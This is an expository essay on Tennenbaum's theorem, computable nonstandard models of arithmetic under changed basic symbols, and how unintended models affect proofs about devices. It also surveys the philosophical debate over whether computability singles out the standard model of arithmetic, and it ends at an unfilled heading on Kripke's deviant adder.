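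Lutz and Walsh (2023), in *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem*, give the example of the integers with addition and the integers with subtraction. We can define x − y as the z for which z + y = x, and x + y as x − ((y − y) − y), so the two structures are equivalent in this sense. The integers with addition and the integers with multiplication are not, because neither operation is definable from the other.

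In a model of either theory, the definitions determine what the other theory's symbols stand for. This gives a model of the other theory with the same elements, and translating back gives the original model.

A structure can be computable in one set of basic symbols and not in another, because the definitions that translate between them can contain quantifiers. In *A theory which really doesn't have a computable model*, Lutz mentions the integers with only their order, where y is the successor of x if x < y and no element lies between them. A program that can only compare elements would have to check infinitely many of them to confirm this, and under some labellings no program can compute which element comes next.

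### Numbers as finite sets

A deeper example uses binary notation to read numbers as sets. The number 11 is 1011 in binary, since 11 = 2³ + 2¹ + 2⁰, so it stands for the set of those exponents, {0, 1, 3}. The members are numbers too, so they also stand for sets, with 0 as the empty set, 1 as {0} and 3 as {0, 1}. In this way every natural number stands for a finite set built up from the empty set, and every such set has exactly one number.

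PA can define this membership relation, using a formula for "the digit of y at position x is 1". Conversely, a theory of finite sets can give each set a number by adding up 2ⁿ for the numbers n of its members. It can then define the sum of two sets as the set whose number is the sum of theirs. Richard Kaye and Tin Lok Wong showed in 2007 that PA is definitionally equivalent to a theory whose only basic symbol is ∈, for membership. Its axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, the standard theory of sets), with the axiom that an infinite set exists replaced by its negation. It also has an axiom that every set is a subset of a set containing all the members of its own members. Pakhomov remarks that logicians code finite objects as numbers, and not the other way round, seemingly only because of how the subject developed.

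Tennenbaum's theorem still applies when sets are taken as basic. Ali Enayat, James Schmerl and Albert Visser proved that this theory of finite sets has no computable nonstandard model. A nonstandard model has an element whose ordinary members are exactly the numbers in C, the set from Tennenbaum's proof that no program can decide. A program for ∈ could therefore decide C if it could also find the label of each ordinary number n.

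*Computable quotient presentations of models of arithmetic and set theory* (Godziszewski and Hamkins, 2017) gives a method by which a program can compute n + 1 from n. The model contains a set of all the pairs (n, n + 1) with n below some nonstandard number. Set theorists code a pair (n, m) as {{n}, {n, m}}. We give the program the label of this set of pairs, and the labels of two more sets that let it recognise which sets have one member and which have two. To find n + 1, the program searches the pairs for one that contains {n}, finds the two-element set in that pair, and takes the member that isn't n.

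### A relation with a witness

Pakhomov's solution was to replace ∈ with a three-place relation S (which has nothing to do with the successor function) such that

x ∈ y ↔ ∀z S(x, y, z).

S is definable from ∈, and this formula defines ∈ from S. The theory with S as its only basic symbol is therefore definitionally equivalent to the theory of finite sets, and so to PA.

Suppose a program computes S in some model. If x is not a member of y, the program can detect this by trying one z after another until S(x, y, z) is false. If x is a member of y, the search never ends, so it cannot confirm membership.

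This isn't quite enough to block Tennenbaum's argument, because a trick that Godziszewski and Hamkins use for another purpose would get round the obstacle. The model has an element a whose ordinary members are the numbers in C, and also an element b whose ordinary members are the numbers outside C. Every ordinary n is missing from exactly one of them. A program could therefore search for refutations of "n ∈ a" and "n ∈ b" at the same time, and whichever it found would settle whether n is in C. Since no program can decide C, the program must fail at the earlier step of finding the label of n. So in a nonstandard model where S is computable, no program can get from the label of each number to the label of the next.

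### Reusing wrong guesses

To get a computable nonstandard model, Pakhomov needed S to be very flexible. He defines it on the sets level by level. At each stage, he picks a new set w to realise each possible pattern of S-relations between w and some of the existing sets. Each new set encodes its own pattern, so different patterns get different sets. The only restriction is that S(a, b, w) must be true whenever a ∈ b. S is also true of any triple that the stages don't cover.

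The restriction makes x ∈ y equivalent to ∀z S(x, y, z). If x ∈ y, the restriction forces S(x, y, z) to be true for every z. If x ∉ y, the restriction allows a pattern in which S(x, y, w) is false, and some w realises that pattern. Without the restriction, every pattern would occur and S would be too uniform to define membership, as Duarte Maia explains in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*.

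PA together with the sentence "PA is inconsistent" has only nonstandard models, and we can translate this theory into the language of ∈ and S. The usual construction needs an oracle, but a program can guess instead. It treats a set of sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction, then changes its answer. Each answer changes only finitely often, so it is eventually right, although there is no signal when it becomes right.

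The difficulty is that a computable model needs final answers. Once the program has output that S(4, 7, 9) is false, it can't retract this, even if it later finds that its description of the element labelled 9 was contradictory. In most constructions the label 9 would then be useless, but here the program can give it to another element. Its answers about 9 so far specify a pattern of S-relations with finitely many other elements, and S guarantees that some element of the model realises any allowed pattern.

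The program ranks its guesses so that its patterns stay allowed. When a guess fails, the program keeps the elements it introduced before that guess and reassigns the labels of the later ones. Every label eventually settles on one element, and every element eventually has a label. The values of S are computable from the start, but finding which element a label finally stands for requires an oracle.

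More generally, Pakhomov proved that any consistent extension of the theory of S has a computable model if a program can list the extension's axioms. The same method works for ZF, which has no computable model in its usual language but is definitionally equivalent to a theory that has one.

### How far a change of symbols can go

The method does not work for true arithmetic. Pakhomov proved that no theory definitionally equivalent to true arithmetic has a computable model that corresponds to a nonstandard model of arithmetic. In such a theory, a formula in the new symbols, with a fixed number of quantifiers, would define membership in a coded set. If the model were computable, every set of ordinary numbers coded by one of its elements would have an arithmetical definition with only a few more quantifiers than that formula. But a nonstandard model of true arithmetic has an element coding each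 arithmetically definable set, including sets whose definitions need far more quantifiers.

It was less clear what happens between PA and true arithmetic. Logicians classify sentences by how often their quantifiers alternate. A sentence of level 1 (written Π₁) has the form "for all x, …", where any quantifiers in the rest are bounded. "Program p never stops" is an example. Level 2 allows "for all x there is a y such that …", as in "program p stops on every input", and each further level allows one more alternation. Pakhomov conjectured that for every n, some theory equivalent to PA plus all the true sentences of level n has a computable nonstandard model. Duarte Maia proved this in March 2026.

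The proof applies Pakhomov's device repeatedly. Each new relation has one more place than the last, and a quantifier over the extra place recovers the negation of the previous relation. Building a nonstandard model in which the true sentences of level n hold requires an oracle n levels stronger than one for the halting problem. Each new relation lowers the required oracle by one level, so n + 1 relations are enough, and the last has n + 3 places. Whether a three-place relation would always be enough is an open question.

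When n = 1, the axioms include the true sentences of level 1, so a machine that really runs forever cannot stop at a nonstandard step in any model of the axioms. A nonstandard model can therefore be computable in suitable symbols and still correctly represent which machines stop.

Pakhomov also asked whether, for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, some change of symbols produces a computable model. Lutz and Walsh showed that the answer is no. Their counterexample, which is much simpler than arithmetic, has symbols for 0, successor, predecessor and one property that elements can have or lack. The axioms make the elements form chains like the integers. If we go through the elements 0, 1, 2 and so on, writing 1 for each that has the property and 0 for each that lacks it, the axioms require the resulting sequence to be an infinite path through a certain tree of binary strings.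 A program can check whether a string belongs to the tree, but no program can compute an infinite path through it, so no model of the theory is computable.

Ruling out every equivalent theory as well requires a tree whose paths are hard even to guess. Whichever path is chosen, no program should be able to produce, for every n, a list of roughly n² candidates that includes the path's first n digits. Tennenbaum's proof suggests a computable tree whose paths are the sets that separate A from B. None of these sets is computable, but the tree fails the stronger requirement because A itself is easy to guess. A program can list the members of A as they turn up and write down a new candidate whenever one below n appears. This gives at most n + 1 candidates, and the last is correct. Lutz and Walsh use a tree whose paths are all random in a technical sense, which makes such lists impossible.

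The rest of their proof depends on how little the theory can express. Each of its formulas combines conditions that tie any given element to only a limited number of others, and this remains true whatever symbols we take as basic. A program with access to a computable model of an equivalent theory could therefore produce the forbidden list of candidates. Unlike arithmetic, the Lutz–Walsh theory cannot define a relation as contrived as S.

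### More than one name for an element

Godziszewski and Hamkins relax a different condition by letting an element have more than one name. In what they call a computable quotient presentation, programs compute the basic operations on names, and a separate relation, which need not be computable, determines which names belong to the same element. The nonstandard models of PA that use expressions as names have presentations of this kind, so the remaining question is how complicated that relation has to be.

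If a program can list all the pairs of names that belong to the same element, the model must be standard. The proof uses a pair of elements like a and b above, coded by prime divisors. For each n, the program searches for a multiple of pₙ that equals a or one that equals b, and exactly one of these exists. If a program can instead list all the pairs of names that belong to different elements, the model can be nonstandard. Godziszewski and Hamkins ruled out only the nonstandard models in which the programs that stop are exactly those that actually stop. Bakhadyr Khoussainov had conjectured that some nonstandard model has a presentation of this second kind. Godziszewski (2019) presented a construction of one in *Π01-computable quotient presentations of nonstandard models of arithmetic*, a talk on joint work with Leo Harrington and Theodore Slaman. "PA is inconsistent" is true in that model.

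Whether a nonstandard model has a computable quotient presentation also depends on which symbols are basic. Suppose we also require a program to decide, from two names, whether x < y. PA can already define this relation from addition, so adding the symbol doesn't strengthen the theory. But two names belong to different elements exactly when one element is less than the other, so the program could now decide sameness and keep a single name for each element. That would give a computable nonstandard model of PA, which Tennenbaum's theorem rules out. Godziszewski and Hamkins prove that when ∈ is the basic symbol, no nonstandard model of finite set theory has a computable quotient presentation, however complicated the relation of sameness is. PA without < as a basic symbol does have nonstandard models with such presentations, although the two theories are definitionally equivalent.

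### Which operations have to be computable?

Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, discuss a proposal that uses Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how our arithmetic comes to be about one structure. The proposal takes the intended models to be those in which addition and multiplication are computable. By the theorem, these are all isomorphic to the standard model.

Pakhomov's result shows that Tennenbaum's theorem depends on taking addition and multiplication as the basic symbols. The condition "the intended model is computable" singles out the standard model if we write our theory with + and ·, but it also admits a nonstandard model if we write the theory with S. The two theories are equivalent, so their content gives no reason to prefer one set of symbols. Anyone who imposes the condition must already have chosen which operations are to be computable, so computability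 alone does not single out the standard model.

A defender of the proposal can reply that nobody makes this choice arbitrarily. People learn to count, add and multiply long before they see any axioms, and nobody calculates with S. Carrara, Plebani and Martino, in *Computability, Finiteness and the Standard Model of Arithmetic*, attribute to Leon Horsten, and reject, the view that our arithmetical words get their reference partly from principles we know and partly from our ability to compute. On this view the relevant operations are the ones we use, and Tennenbaum's theorem applies to those.

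The reply is good, and the models give it some support. No program can compute successor in a nonstandard model where S is computable, so requiring successor to be computable as well would be enough to exclude all these models. S is also an artificial relation. Duarte Maia leaves open whether any natural theory equivalent to PA, meaning one that mathematicians other than logicians have studied, has a computable nonstandard model. If someone found such a theory, and people did calculate with its basic operations, the reply would be much weaker.

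Even if the reply succeeds, it relies on the fact that people add and multiply, which no axiom of PA states. An engineer who tried to repair a specification by requiring a computable model would have to say which operations must be computable.

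## Which statements an unintended model can change

An unintended model is harmless if every requirement in the specification has the same truth value there as in the intended model. For a device that works in steps, we can tell from a requirement's quantifiers whether its truth value could differ between the natural numbers and a nonstandard model of PA.

### A search that ends at a step with no number

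The standard example of a disagreement is a machine that searches through the proofs in PA and stops if it finds a contradiction. The machine really runs forever, but PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The machine therefore stops at a nonstandard step in some model of PA.

An engineer might try to prove by induction that the machine keeps running. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* shows where the attempt fails. PA proves that the machine is running at step 0, but the engineer must also show that if it is running at any step t, it is still running at step t + 1. In the model just described, there is a first step at which the machine has stopped, and it was still running at the step before. The implication is false in that model, so PA cannot prove it.

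Such machines can be fairly small. A Turing machine's program is a table with a few entries for each state, so the number of states measures the program's length. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 372-state machine, published by Matthew House in February 2026, that runs forever although PA cannot prove that it does. In October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov found one with 215 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF. PA cannot prove that this one runs forever either, because PA would then also prove its own consistency. The earliest machine in the wiki's table, from 2016, has 7,910 states. Scott Aaronson, one of its two inventors, has conjectured that ten states are enough for such a machine.

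### Four requirements on a device

If a device's program fixes what it does at every step, then for each ordinary number t, PA can reproduce the first t steps of the calculation. It can therefore correctly prove facts such as whether the device is off at step t or inside its permitted region. Models of PA agree on these facts, so they can disagree about a requirement only because of its quantifiers.

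| Requirement | Form | If the device really meets it | If the device really violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off within 1,000 steps | ∃t ≤ 1000 Off(t) | True in every model | False in every model |
| Eventually off | ∃t Off(t) | True in every model | Can be true in some models |
| Never leaves the region | ∀t Inside(t) | Can be false in some models | False in every model |
| Every request is eventually answered | ∀t (Request(t) → ∃u > t Answer(t, u)) | Can be false in some models | Can be true in some models |

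(Answer(t, u) means that at step u the device answers the request it received at step t.)

In every model of PA, the only numbers up to 1,000 are 0, 1, 2, …, 1,000. The first requirement is therefore shorthand for 1,001 claims joined by "or", and a calculation settles each of them. *Introduction to Peano Arithmetic* (van Oosten, 1999) states the general rule that if all the quantifiers in a sentence have explicit bounds, PA proves the sentence when it is true and refutes it when it is false.

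"Eventually off" sets no bound on when the device switches off. If the device does switch off, it does so at some ordinary step. PA proves that it is off at that step, so "eventually off" is true in every model of PA. The same holds for any true Σ₁ sentence, which says that there is a step meeting a condition that a finite calculation can check. Smith notes in *Back to Basics* that even Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without the induction schema, proves every true Σ₁ sentence. But if the device never switches off, some model may still contain a nonstandard step at which it does. This happens if the device switches off when a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds.

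"Never leaves the region" is the negation of "leaves the region at some step", so if the device does leave, the statement is false in every model, because the device leaves at an ordinary step. If the device never leaves, the statement may still be false in some model that contains a nonstandard step at which it does. For example, a vehicle might stay parked while it searches for a contradiction in PA, and drive out of the region if it finds one. In reality it stays parked forever, but PA cannot prove this, so in some model of PA the vehicle leaves at a nonstandard step.

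An unintended model can change the truth value of the fourth requirement in either direction. Suppose a device receives a single request, at step 0, and answers it when the search finds a contradiction. The device never answers the request, but in some models it answers at a nonstandard step. Now suppose another device receives a request at every step. It ignores the request if the number of the step codes a proof of a contradiction from PA, and otherwise answers it at the next step. No ordinary number codes such a proof, so this device answers every request. In a model where "PA is inconsistent" is true, however, it ignores at least one request, at a nonstandard step. PA proves that the device answers request 0, request 1, and so on for each ordinary number, but not that it answers every request.

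*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives engineers a similar classification, which sorts requirements by how often something good has to happen. It must happen always in a safety requirement, such as "never leaves the region", at least once in a guarantee requirement, such as "eventually off", and infinitely many times in a recurrence requirement. The fourth requirement is a recurrence requirement if one answer settles all earlier requests, because it then says that moments with no outstanding requests keep coming back. Engineers typically prove a safety requirement by showing that it holds at the start and that every action of the program preserves it, and this kind of proof fails for the searching machine.

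### A false axiom can certify a shutdown

So far the theory has been PA, whose axioms are true of the natural numbers. Let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is, but its extra axiom is false.

T proves that the searching machine stops, because its extra axiom amounts to that claim. It also proves that the machine has not stopped by step 0, by step 1, and so on for every ordinary number, because PA proves each of these claims. Smith's notes define a theory as ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks it. An ω-inconsistent theory cannot be true of the natural numbers, but it can still be consistent. A proof can use only finitely many of the denials, and those leave open the possibility that the machine stops at a later step.

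Suppose a device switches off when the search ends, and its engineer has to prove that it eventually switches off. The proof takes a few lines in T. A proof checker would accept it, because every line follows from the axioms by correct rules, but the device will run forever.

An engineer who would never knowingly add the axiom that PA is inconsistent might still assume that some subroutine always finishes. If the subroutine runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does, the assumption is false but consistent with PA. Testing cannot refute it either, since a test of any length shows only that the subroutine has not finished yet. Running only programs that come with a proof that they stop would not help, because a computer that took those proofs from T would start the searching machine and wait forever.

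To trust such proofs, we need to know that every "there is a step" sentence the theory proves is true. Logicians call this property Σ₁-soundness, and it is stronger than consistency.

A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false "at every step" sentence, even if some of its axioms are false. Suppose such a theory proved that a device never leaves its region, but the device left it at step 5,000. PA would prove that the device is outside the region at step 5,000, so the theory would contradict itself. For the same reason, such a theory never proves a false sentence whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds. So T does not prove that the searching machine stops within 1,000 steps, or within 10¹⁰⁰.

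An explicit time limit is thus a good remedy. "Off within 1,000 steps" has the same truth value in every model of PA, and no consistent theory containing PA can prove it falsely. The fourth requirement becomes "every request is answered within 1,000 steps", or

∀t (Request(t) → ∃u ≤ t + 1000 Answer(t, u)).

This is now an "at every step" sentence. The engineer may still be unable to prove it because of the extra models, but any proof from a consistent theory containing PA will be correct.

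The limit has to be a number that one can write down or calculate. "The machine stops by step K, where K is the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction from PA" does not meet this requirement. T proves that K exists, but K is nonstandard in every model of T, so the statement excludes nothing that could actually happen.

There is also no general method for finding a time limit. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually stop. Anyone who knew BB(215) could in principle run Reshetnikov's machine for that many steps, see that it had not stopped, and conclude that it never would. According to BusyBeaverWiki, PA could therefore prove the consistency of ZF if the true value of BB(215) were added as an axiom. But Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*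 explains that these numbers grow faster than any computable function, and that any fixed set of axioms for mathematics can establish only finitely many of them. An engineer has to get a time limit from the design of the particular device.

Dropping every requirement that contains "eventually" would be worse. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification for programs that share a resource, which requires only that no two programs use it at once. A system in which no program ever gets to use the resource satisfies this specification.

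### Lost proofs and false proofs

If every axiom of a theory is true in the intended model, every sentence the theory proves is also true there, because a provable sentence is true in all models of the theory, including the intended one. This holds no matter how many other models there are or how strange they are.

Unintended models can only reduce what the axioms prove. If a true sentence is false in one of these models, it does not follow from the axioms. PA therefore cannot prove that the searching machine runs forever, but it also cannot prove that the machine stops. If the rules forbid switching on a device until someone has proved it safe, a safe device may stay off because no such proof exists. Adding true axioms can sometimes make the missing proof possible. For example, ZF proves that PA is consistent and hence that the searching machine never stops.

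The false certificate in T arises because T's axioms exclude the intended model, the natural numbers, and not because T has unintended models. Every model of T is also a model of PA, so T has fewer models than PA. A specification is dangerous when its axioms exclude the intended model, and someone who keeps adding axioms to eliminate unintended models may exclude the intended one too.

The guarantee also depends on our judgement that whatever PA proves is true. We accept this because we understand PA's axioms as truths about the natural numbers. But PA does not prove every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A", as the LessWrong page *standard provability predicate* notes. For example, it does not prove the sentence in which A is 0 = 1, which expresses PA's consistency.

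### A program whose output depends on the model

If a program stops on every input in the standard model, its output on each ordinary input is the same in every model, because each output appears at an ordinary step. By contrast, a program that may run forever can produce nothing in the standard model and still have an output for every input in some nonstandard model, as Gitman (2017) observes in *Computable processes which produce any desired output in the right nonstandard model*.

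The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin found an extreme example, a program now known as the universal algorithm, which prints a list of numbers. PA proves that the list is finite, and in the standard model it is empty. But for any finite list of ordinary numbers, there is a model of PA in which the same program prints exactly that list.

Hamkins (2018), in *The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm*, gives a simplified version that works in stages. At each stage, the program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "this is not the last stage to succeed, with exactly the list s as its output". If it finds one, the stage succeeds, and the program prints s and moves on to the next stage. The program can refer to its own text because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard theorem about computation. PA's axioms form an infinite list, and each successful stage must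 use a shorter initial part of that list than the stage before.

Hamkins reports that Albert Visser compared the program to an exile who may enter a country only with a proof that they will later move on. The program likewise prints something only when it has a proof that this will not be its last output.

The restriction explains why the output is finite. The initial parts get shorter with every success, and a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever. PA can prove this, so there is no model in which the program keeps succeeding forever.

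In the standard model no stage succeeds. If any did, there would be a last one, at which the program printed some list s. It would have printed s because PA proves that this was not the last successful stage with output s. But it was the last, so PA would have proved a false sentence, which is impossible. A real computer running this program would search forever and print nothing.

In a nonstandard model M, the "proof" that makes a stage succeed can have nonstandard length. By a theorem of Mostowski, if a sentence of the relevant kind is true in M, then M contains no refutation of it from any fixed finite part of PA's axioms. A successful stage must therefore use an initial part of the axioms that has nonstandard length, which contains every ordinary axiom of PA along with nonstandard ones.

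Suppose that the program has printed the list s in M, perhaps an empty one, and that we want it to print a longer list t that begins with s. (If M is the standard model, we begin with a nonstandard model in which the same sentences are true.)

1. Let n be the first stage that does not succeed in M. Choose a nonstandard number k smaller than the lengths used at all earlier stages. This is possible because those lengths are all nonstandard.
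2. Since stage n does not succeed, M contains no proof from the first k axioms that rules out "stage n is the last to succeed, and it prints the rest of t". Judged from inside M, this sentence is therefore consistent with the first k axioms.
3. Carry out the proof of the completeness theorem inside M. This produces a model N of those axioms and that sentence. N contains all of M and adds new elements only above the old ones.
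4. Because k is nonstandard, the first k axioms include every ordinary axiom of PA. N is therefore a model of PA, and in it the program prints exactly t.

Gitman (2016), in *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models*, describes moving from M to N as extending time. The old steps remain unchanged, and new steps follow them. Everything already printed therefore stays on the list, but the program can print more in the added time, and a further extension can lengthen the list again.

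The universal algorithm is a harder case for a specification than the searching machine, whose behavior can differ in only one way in an unintended model. Suppose the algorithm controls a device that prints numbered commands. The statement "The device never prints command 17" is true, as is the same statement about any other command, but PA cannot prove any of them because each command is printed in some model of PA. Gitman (2017) also gives a version that uses a polynomial equation instead of a program. The equation has no solutions in the natural numbers, but for any finite set of numbers, some model of PA has solutions for exactly those values of one of the unknowns, n.

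Hamkins also found a related program. According to Gitman, for every function from natural numbers to natural numbers, there is a model of PA in which this program computes that function on all ordinary inputs. Even the function that solves the halting problem is included. This does not help anyone solve the problem, because the program gives no output when actually run, and the answers in the model appear only at nonstandard steps.

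Woodin connected the universal algorithm with the distinction between deterministic and nondeterministic processes, which Gitman says the algorithm effectively blurs. That seems right only if all we know about time is that it satisfies PA. The program's text determines every ordinary step, and at each of those steps the program is still searching.

Another axiom can settle what this program does. Hamkins proves that it prints nothing in any model where the sentence "PA is Σ₁-sound" is true. This sentence is true of the natural numbers, so we can safely add it to PA, and the new theory proves that the program never prints anything. But Woodin's theorem applies to every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, so the new theory has its own universal algorithm and leaves just as much undecided about what that algorithm does.

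The theorem also applies to theories with false axioms, such as T. In 2018 Hamkins assumed that the theory's axioms are true in the standard model in order to conclude that the program prints nothing there. Hamkins (2022), in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end*, points out that the theory only needs to be consistent. T proves that at least one stage of its own universal algorithm succeeds, but in reality no stage does.

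## Does being able to compute fix the intended model?

When we say that the universal algorithm really prints nothing, we are talking about the standard model. But the axioms of PA are also true in models where it does print something, so accepting the axioms cannot by itself connect our words to the standard one. Several philosophers have proposed that our ability to add makes up the difference. They argue as follows:

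1. PA is true of the numbers we talk about, so the intended model is a model of PA.
2. We can compute sums, so addition in the intended model is computable.
3. By Tennenbaum's theorem, the standard model is the only model of PA in which addition is computable.
4. Therefore, the intended model is the standard model.

Tennenbaum's theorem is about programs, but people add with pencil and paper, so the argument also needs Church's thesis in its usual form, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following a fixed method. Hermes and Kirst assumed a much stronger principle of the same name. The argument also needs addition, not just counting and comparing, because every countable nonstandard model has a labelling under which a program can count and compare.

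Horsten (2012), in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, traces the argument to a suggestion in Horsten (2001). Later versions differ mainly over what numbers are and what computing is.

### Numerals as the numbers

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that any objects could serve as the natural numbers if they were ordered like 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if there was a method for telling which of two objects came later. In 1996 he decided that the order was enough. Halbach and Horsten instead dropped the condition on order, objecting that it uses the natural numbers to explain what the natural numbers are. They kept the demand for a method and extended it to addition and multiplication, writing that objects we cannot calculate with "are not numbers".

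But it is not obvious what calculating with a number involves. Halbach and Horsten are structuralists, who hold that arithmetic is about a structure and that a number is only a position in it. A position has no parts for a method to work on. When we add, we manipulate symbols such as "5" and "6", which we can tell apart by their shapes. We could require every element of an intended model to have a symbol and addition to be computable on the symbols. But then we would have to know that every element has a symbol, and if we could know that, we could exclude nonstandard models directly by requiring each element to have an ordinary numeral.

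Halbach and Horsten therefore take the symbols themselves as the elements. On their view, which they call computational structuralism, an intended model is a system of notation that satisfies the axioms of PA and in which we can compute. Decimal and binary numerals are two examples, and by Tennenbaum's theorem all such systems are isomorphic. They prefer this approach to second-order logic because adding is a more basic skill than reasoning about all sets of numbers. Horsten gives an example of a structure the view excludes, in which a star serves as 0, some mud as 1, and endlessly many other things, chosen at random, as the remaining numbers. This structure is isomorphic to the natural numbers, but nobody could compute in it.

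Quinon and Zdanowski, in *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, likewise conclude that only some standard models are intended. They count two models as the same only if a program can translate between them. A program can do this for any two models that meet their conditions by starting at zero in each and repeatedly adding 1. They also base the argument on a psychological version of Church's thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a human being can. Discovering a physical device that could compute more would therefore not refute them.

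Quinon and Zdanowski also argue for accepting induction on the grounds that the natural numbers are exactly the objects we reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. But "exactly" means the same as "and there are no other steps", which the engineer could not write in first-order logic.

None of these versions extends to set theory. Halbach and Horsten could not think of a sensible computability requirement for sets, and they suggest that this may not be a fault, because we are less sure of having a single structure in mind when we talk about sets. Requiring membership to be computable would be too strong, because ZF has no computable model in its usual language and set theory would then have no intended model.

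### Adding and counting

The philosopher Øystein Linnebo suggested a simpler account to Horsten: perhaps the axioms and our ability to count up to any number are enough to fix the intended model. Counting each number takes some minimum amount of time, so nobody could count up to a nonstandard number. On this account, we would not need Tennenbaum's theorem.

Horsten replies by comparing what a child must understand to learn counting and to learn addition. A child who learns to count learns that there is always another numeral, which leaves open whether there are also numbers that counting never reaches. The teacher can say that we can count up to every number this way, but to understand this, the child must already have the idea of a finite series of moments, and therefore of a natural number. Learning to add is different, according to Horsten, because the child learns a method for adding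 any two numbers and can use it without having the concept of a method or of finiteness.

The contrast is less sharp than Horsten makes it. "Any two numbers" is as much a generalisation as "all the numbers". If there were numbers that counting never reached, the child's method would not apply to them, because it works on written digits. Anyone who assumes that the method covers everything the child calls a number is already assuming that there are no such numbers. Carrara and colleagues also point out that adding depends on the physical world as much as counting does. If space contracted whenever we put two numerals side by side, we would get the wrong sums.

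Horsten's argument depends on some induction, since weak theories such as Shepherdson's have computable nonstandard models. But people had notations and methods of addition before they relied on induction. Horsten therefore accepts that arithmetic was probably not about a single structure until mathematicians began to use induction, at least implicitly, which was still well before Dedekind wrote down axioms about all sets of numbers.

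### The charge of circularity

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, deny that the argument should reassure anyone who doubts that we can single out the standard model, though they do not think it is unsound. They imagine a sceptic called Thoralf, after Skolem, who may be happy with abstract objects in general. He is troubled that PA has many non-isomorphic models and that nothing in the practice of proving theorems from PA seems to favour one of them.

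Button and Smith compare the argument with one that uses the much easier theorem that a model of PA is standard if every element has only finitely many elements below it. Someone might argue that when we learn to count backwards, we see that we would reach 0 from any number in finitely many steps. It would follow that every number has only finitely many predecessors, and so the intended model is the standard one.

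This would not help Thoralf, because to understand "finitely many" he would have to know which numbers are finite, and that is what he is asking. But "computable" raises the same difficulty, because it means that some program produces the value after a finite number of steps. That number has no upper limit, so "finite" has to cover every natural number and nothing else. Anyone who understands Tennenbaum's theorem as intended has therefore already singled out the natural numbers.

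Walter Dean, who discussed the argument in 2002, hoped to avoid the circularity with a stricter notion, computability in polynomial time. A program runs in polynomial time if there are fixed numbers c and k such that it takes at most c·nᵏ steps on any input of length n. Button and Smith answer that c, k and n have to be ordinary numbers, so this notion also presupposes the ordinary numbers. They report that Dean has since come to doubt a more sophisticated version of the proposal.

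Dean later restated the difficulty in *Models and Computability* (2014). As Nuno Maia explains in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic* (2019), Dean observed that PA proves the arithmetical sentence "some program computes addition". The program can follow the axioms: to add y to x, it takes the successor of x, then the successor of the result, and so on, y times in all. PA proves by induction on y that the program always halts, so the sentence is true in every model of PA. If a and b are elements of a model and b is nonstandard, the model contains a run of the program that computes a + b and stops at a nonstandard step, like the run that finds a contradiction in PA.

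Adding "addition is computable" to the axioms would not exclude nonstandard models, because in Tennenbaum's theorem a program has to finish after a finite number of steps, and no formula of arithmetic expresses that restriction in a nonstandard model.

### Computing as a practical skill

Halbach and Horsten foresaw part of this objection. They agree that the mathematical definition of computability is useless for their purpose, because it presupposes numbers or sets. They rely instead on a practical notion. People can follow methods for many tasks, such as checking whether a formula is well formed or identifying a mushroom, without any theory of numbers. Their account starts with a skill in manipulating signs and then uses Church's thesis to connect that skill with the programs in the theorem.

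Button and Smith reply that we can add numbers of manageable size, but nobody will ever write out and add two numbers with 10¹⁰⁰ digits each. If "computable" means what people can actually do, then addition is not computable even in the standard model. If it means what we could do in principle, with enough time and paper, then "enough" means any finite amount, and Thoralf will ask which amounts are finite.

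Supporters of the argument from counting backwards could defend it in the same way, by saying that a number is finite if someone could write it as a row of strokes. Halbach and Horsten would not accept this, since they reject accounts that require us to tell standard numerals from nonstandard ones. Yet their own account requires us to tell standard computations from nonstandard ones, which Button and Smith consider at least as hard.

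This rejoinder seems decisive if the argument is supposed to convince Thoralf. But in his 2012 paper, Horsten assumes that we refer to the natural numbers and asks how we came to do so, much as a philosopher might ask how we refer to water molecules without first refuting people who doubt that there are any. For his purposes, it is enough that the child's sums end after finitely many steps, even if she does not know that they do. Carrara and colleagues object that the question is what distinguishes the standard model from all the others, and that presupposing we have singled it out does not help to answer it.

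### "Just more theory"

Hilary Putnam had already given a more general form of the circularity objection. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) considered the idea that words refer to things through causal connections, and replied that a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". If we add it to everything else we believe, the enlarged theory still has many models, and the word "causes" stands for different relations in different models. Philosophers now call this the "just more theory" move. Applied to "computable", it gives the result that Dean found in PA. Putnam also made the related point, which he credited to Ludwig Wittgenstein, that we are already doing mathematics when we talk about what an ideal machine could compute, so such talk cannot settle what mathematics is about.

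Horsten answers that our informal talk of algorithms belongs to a language we already understand, and is not a string of symbols that still needs an interpretation. We have to express our arguments in our mother tongue, and we have no more basic language to fall back on. Putnam reached a similar conclusion at the end of *Models and Reality*, which rejects the idea that we could know how to use our language and still have to find an interpretation for it: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

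But this requires Putnam to hold that understanding a sentence consists in knowing how to verify it, not in knowing what would make it true whether or not anyone could find out. That view has trouble with claims such as "this machine never stops". If the machine runs forever but nobody could ever establish that it does, it is unclear what would make the claim true. Horsten does not adopt this view, and simply assumes that arithmetic is about one structure.

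### Kripke's deviant adder

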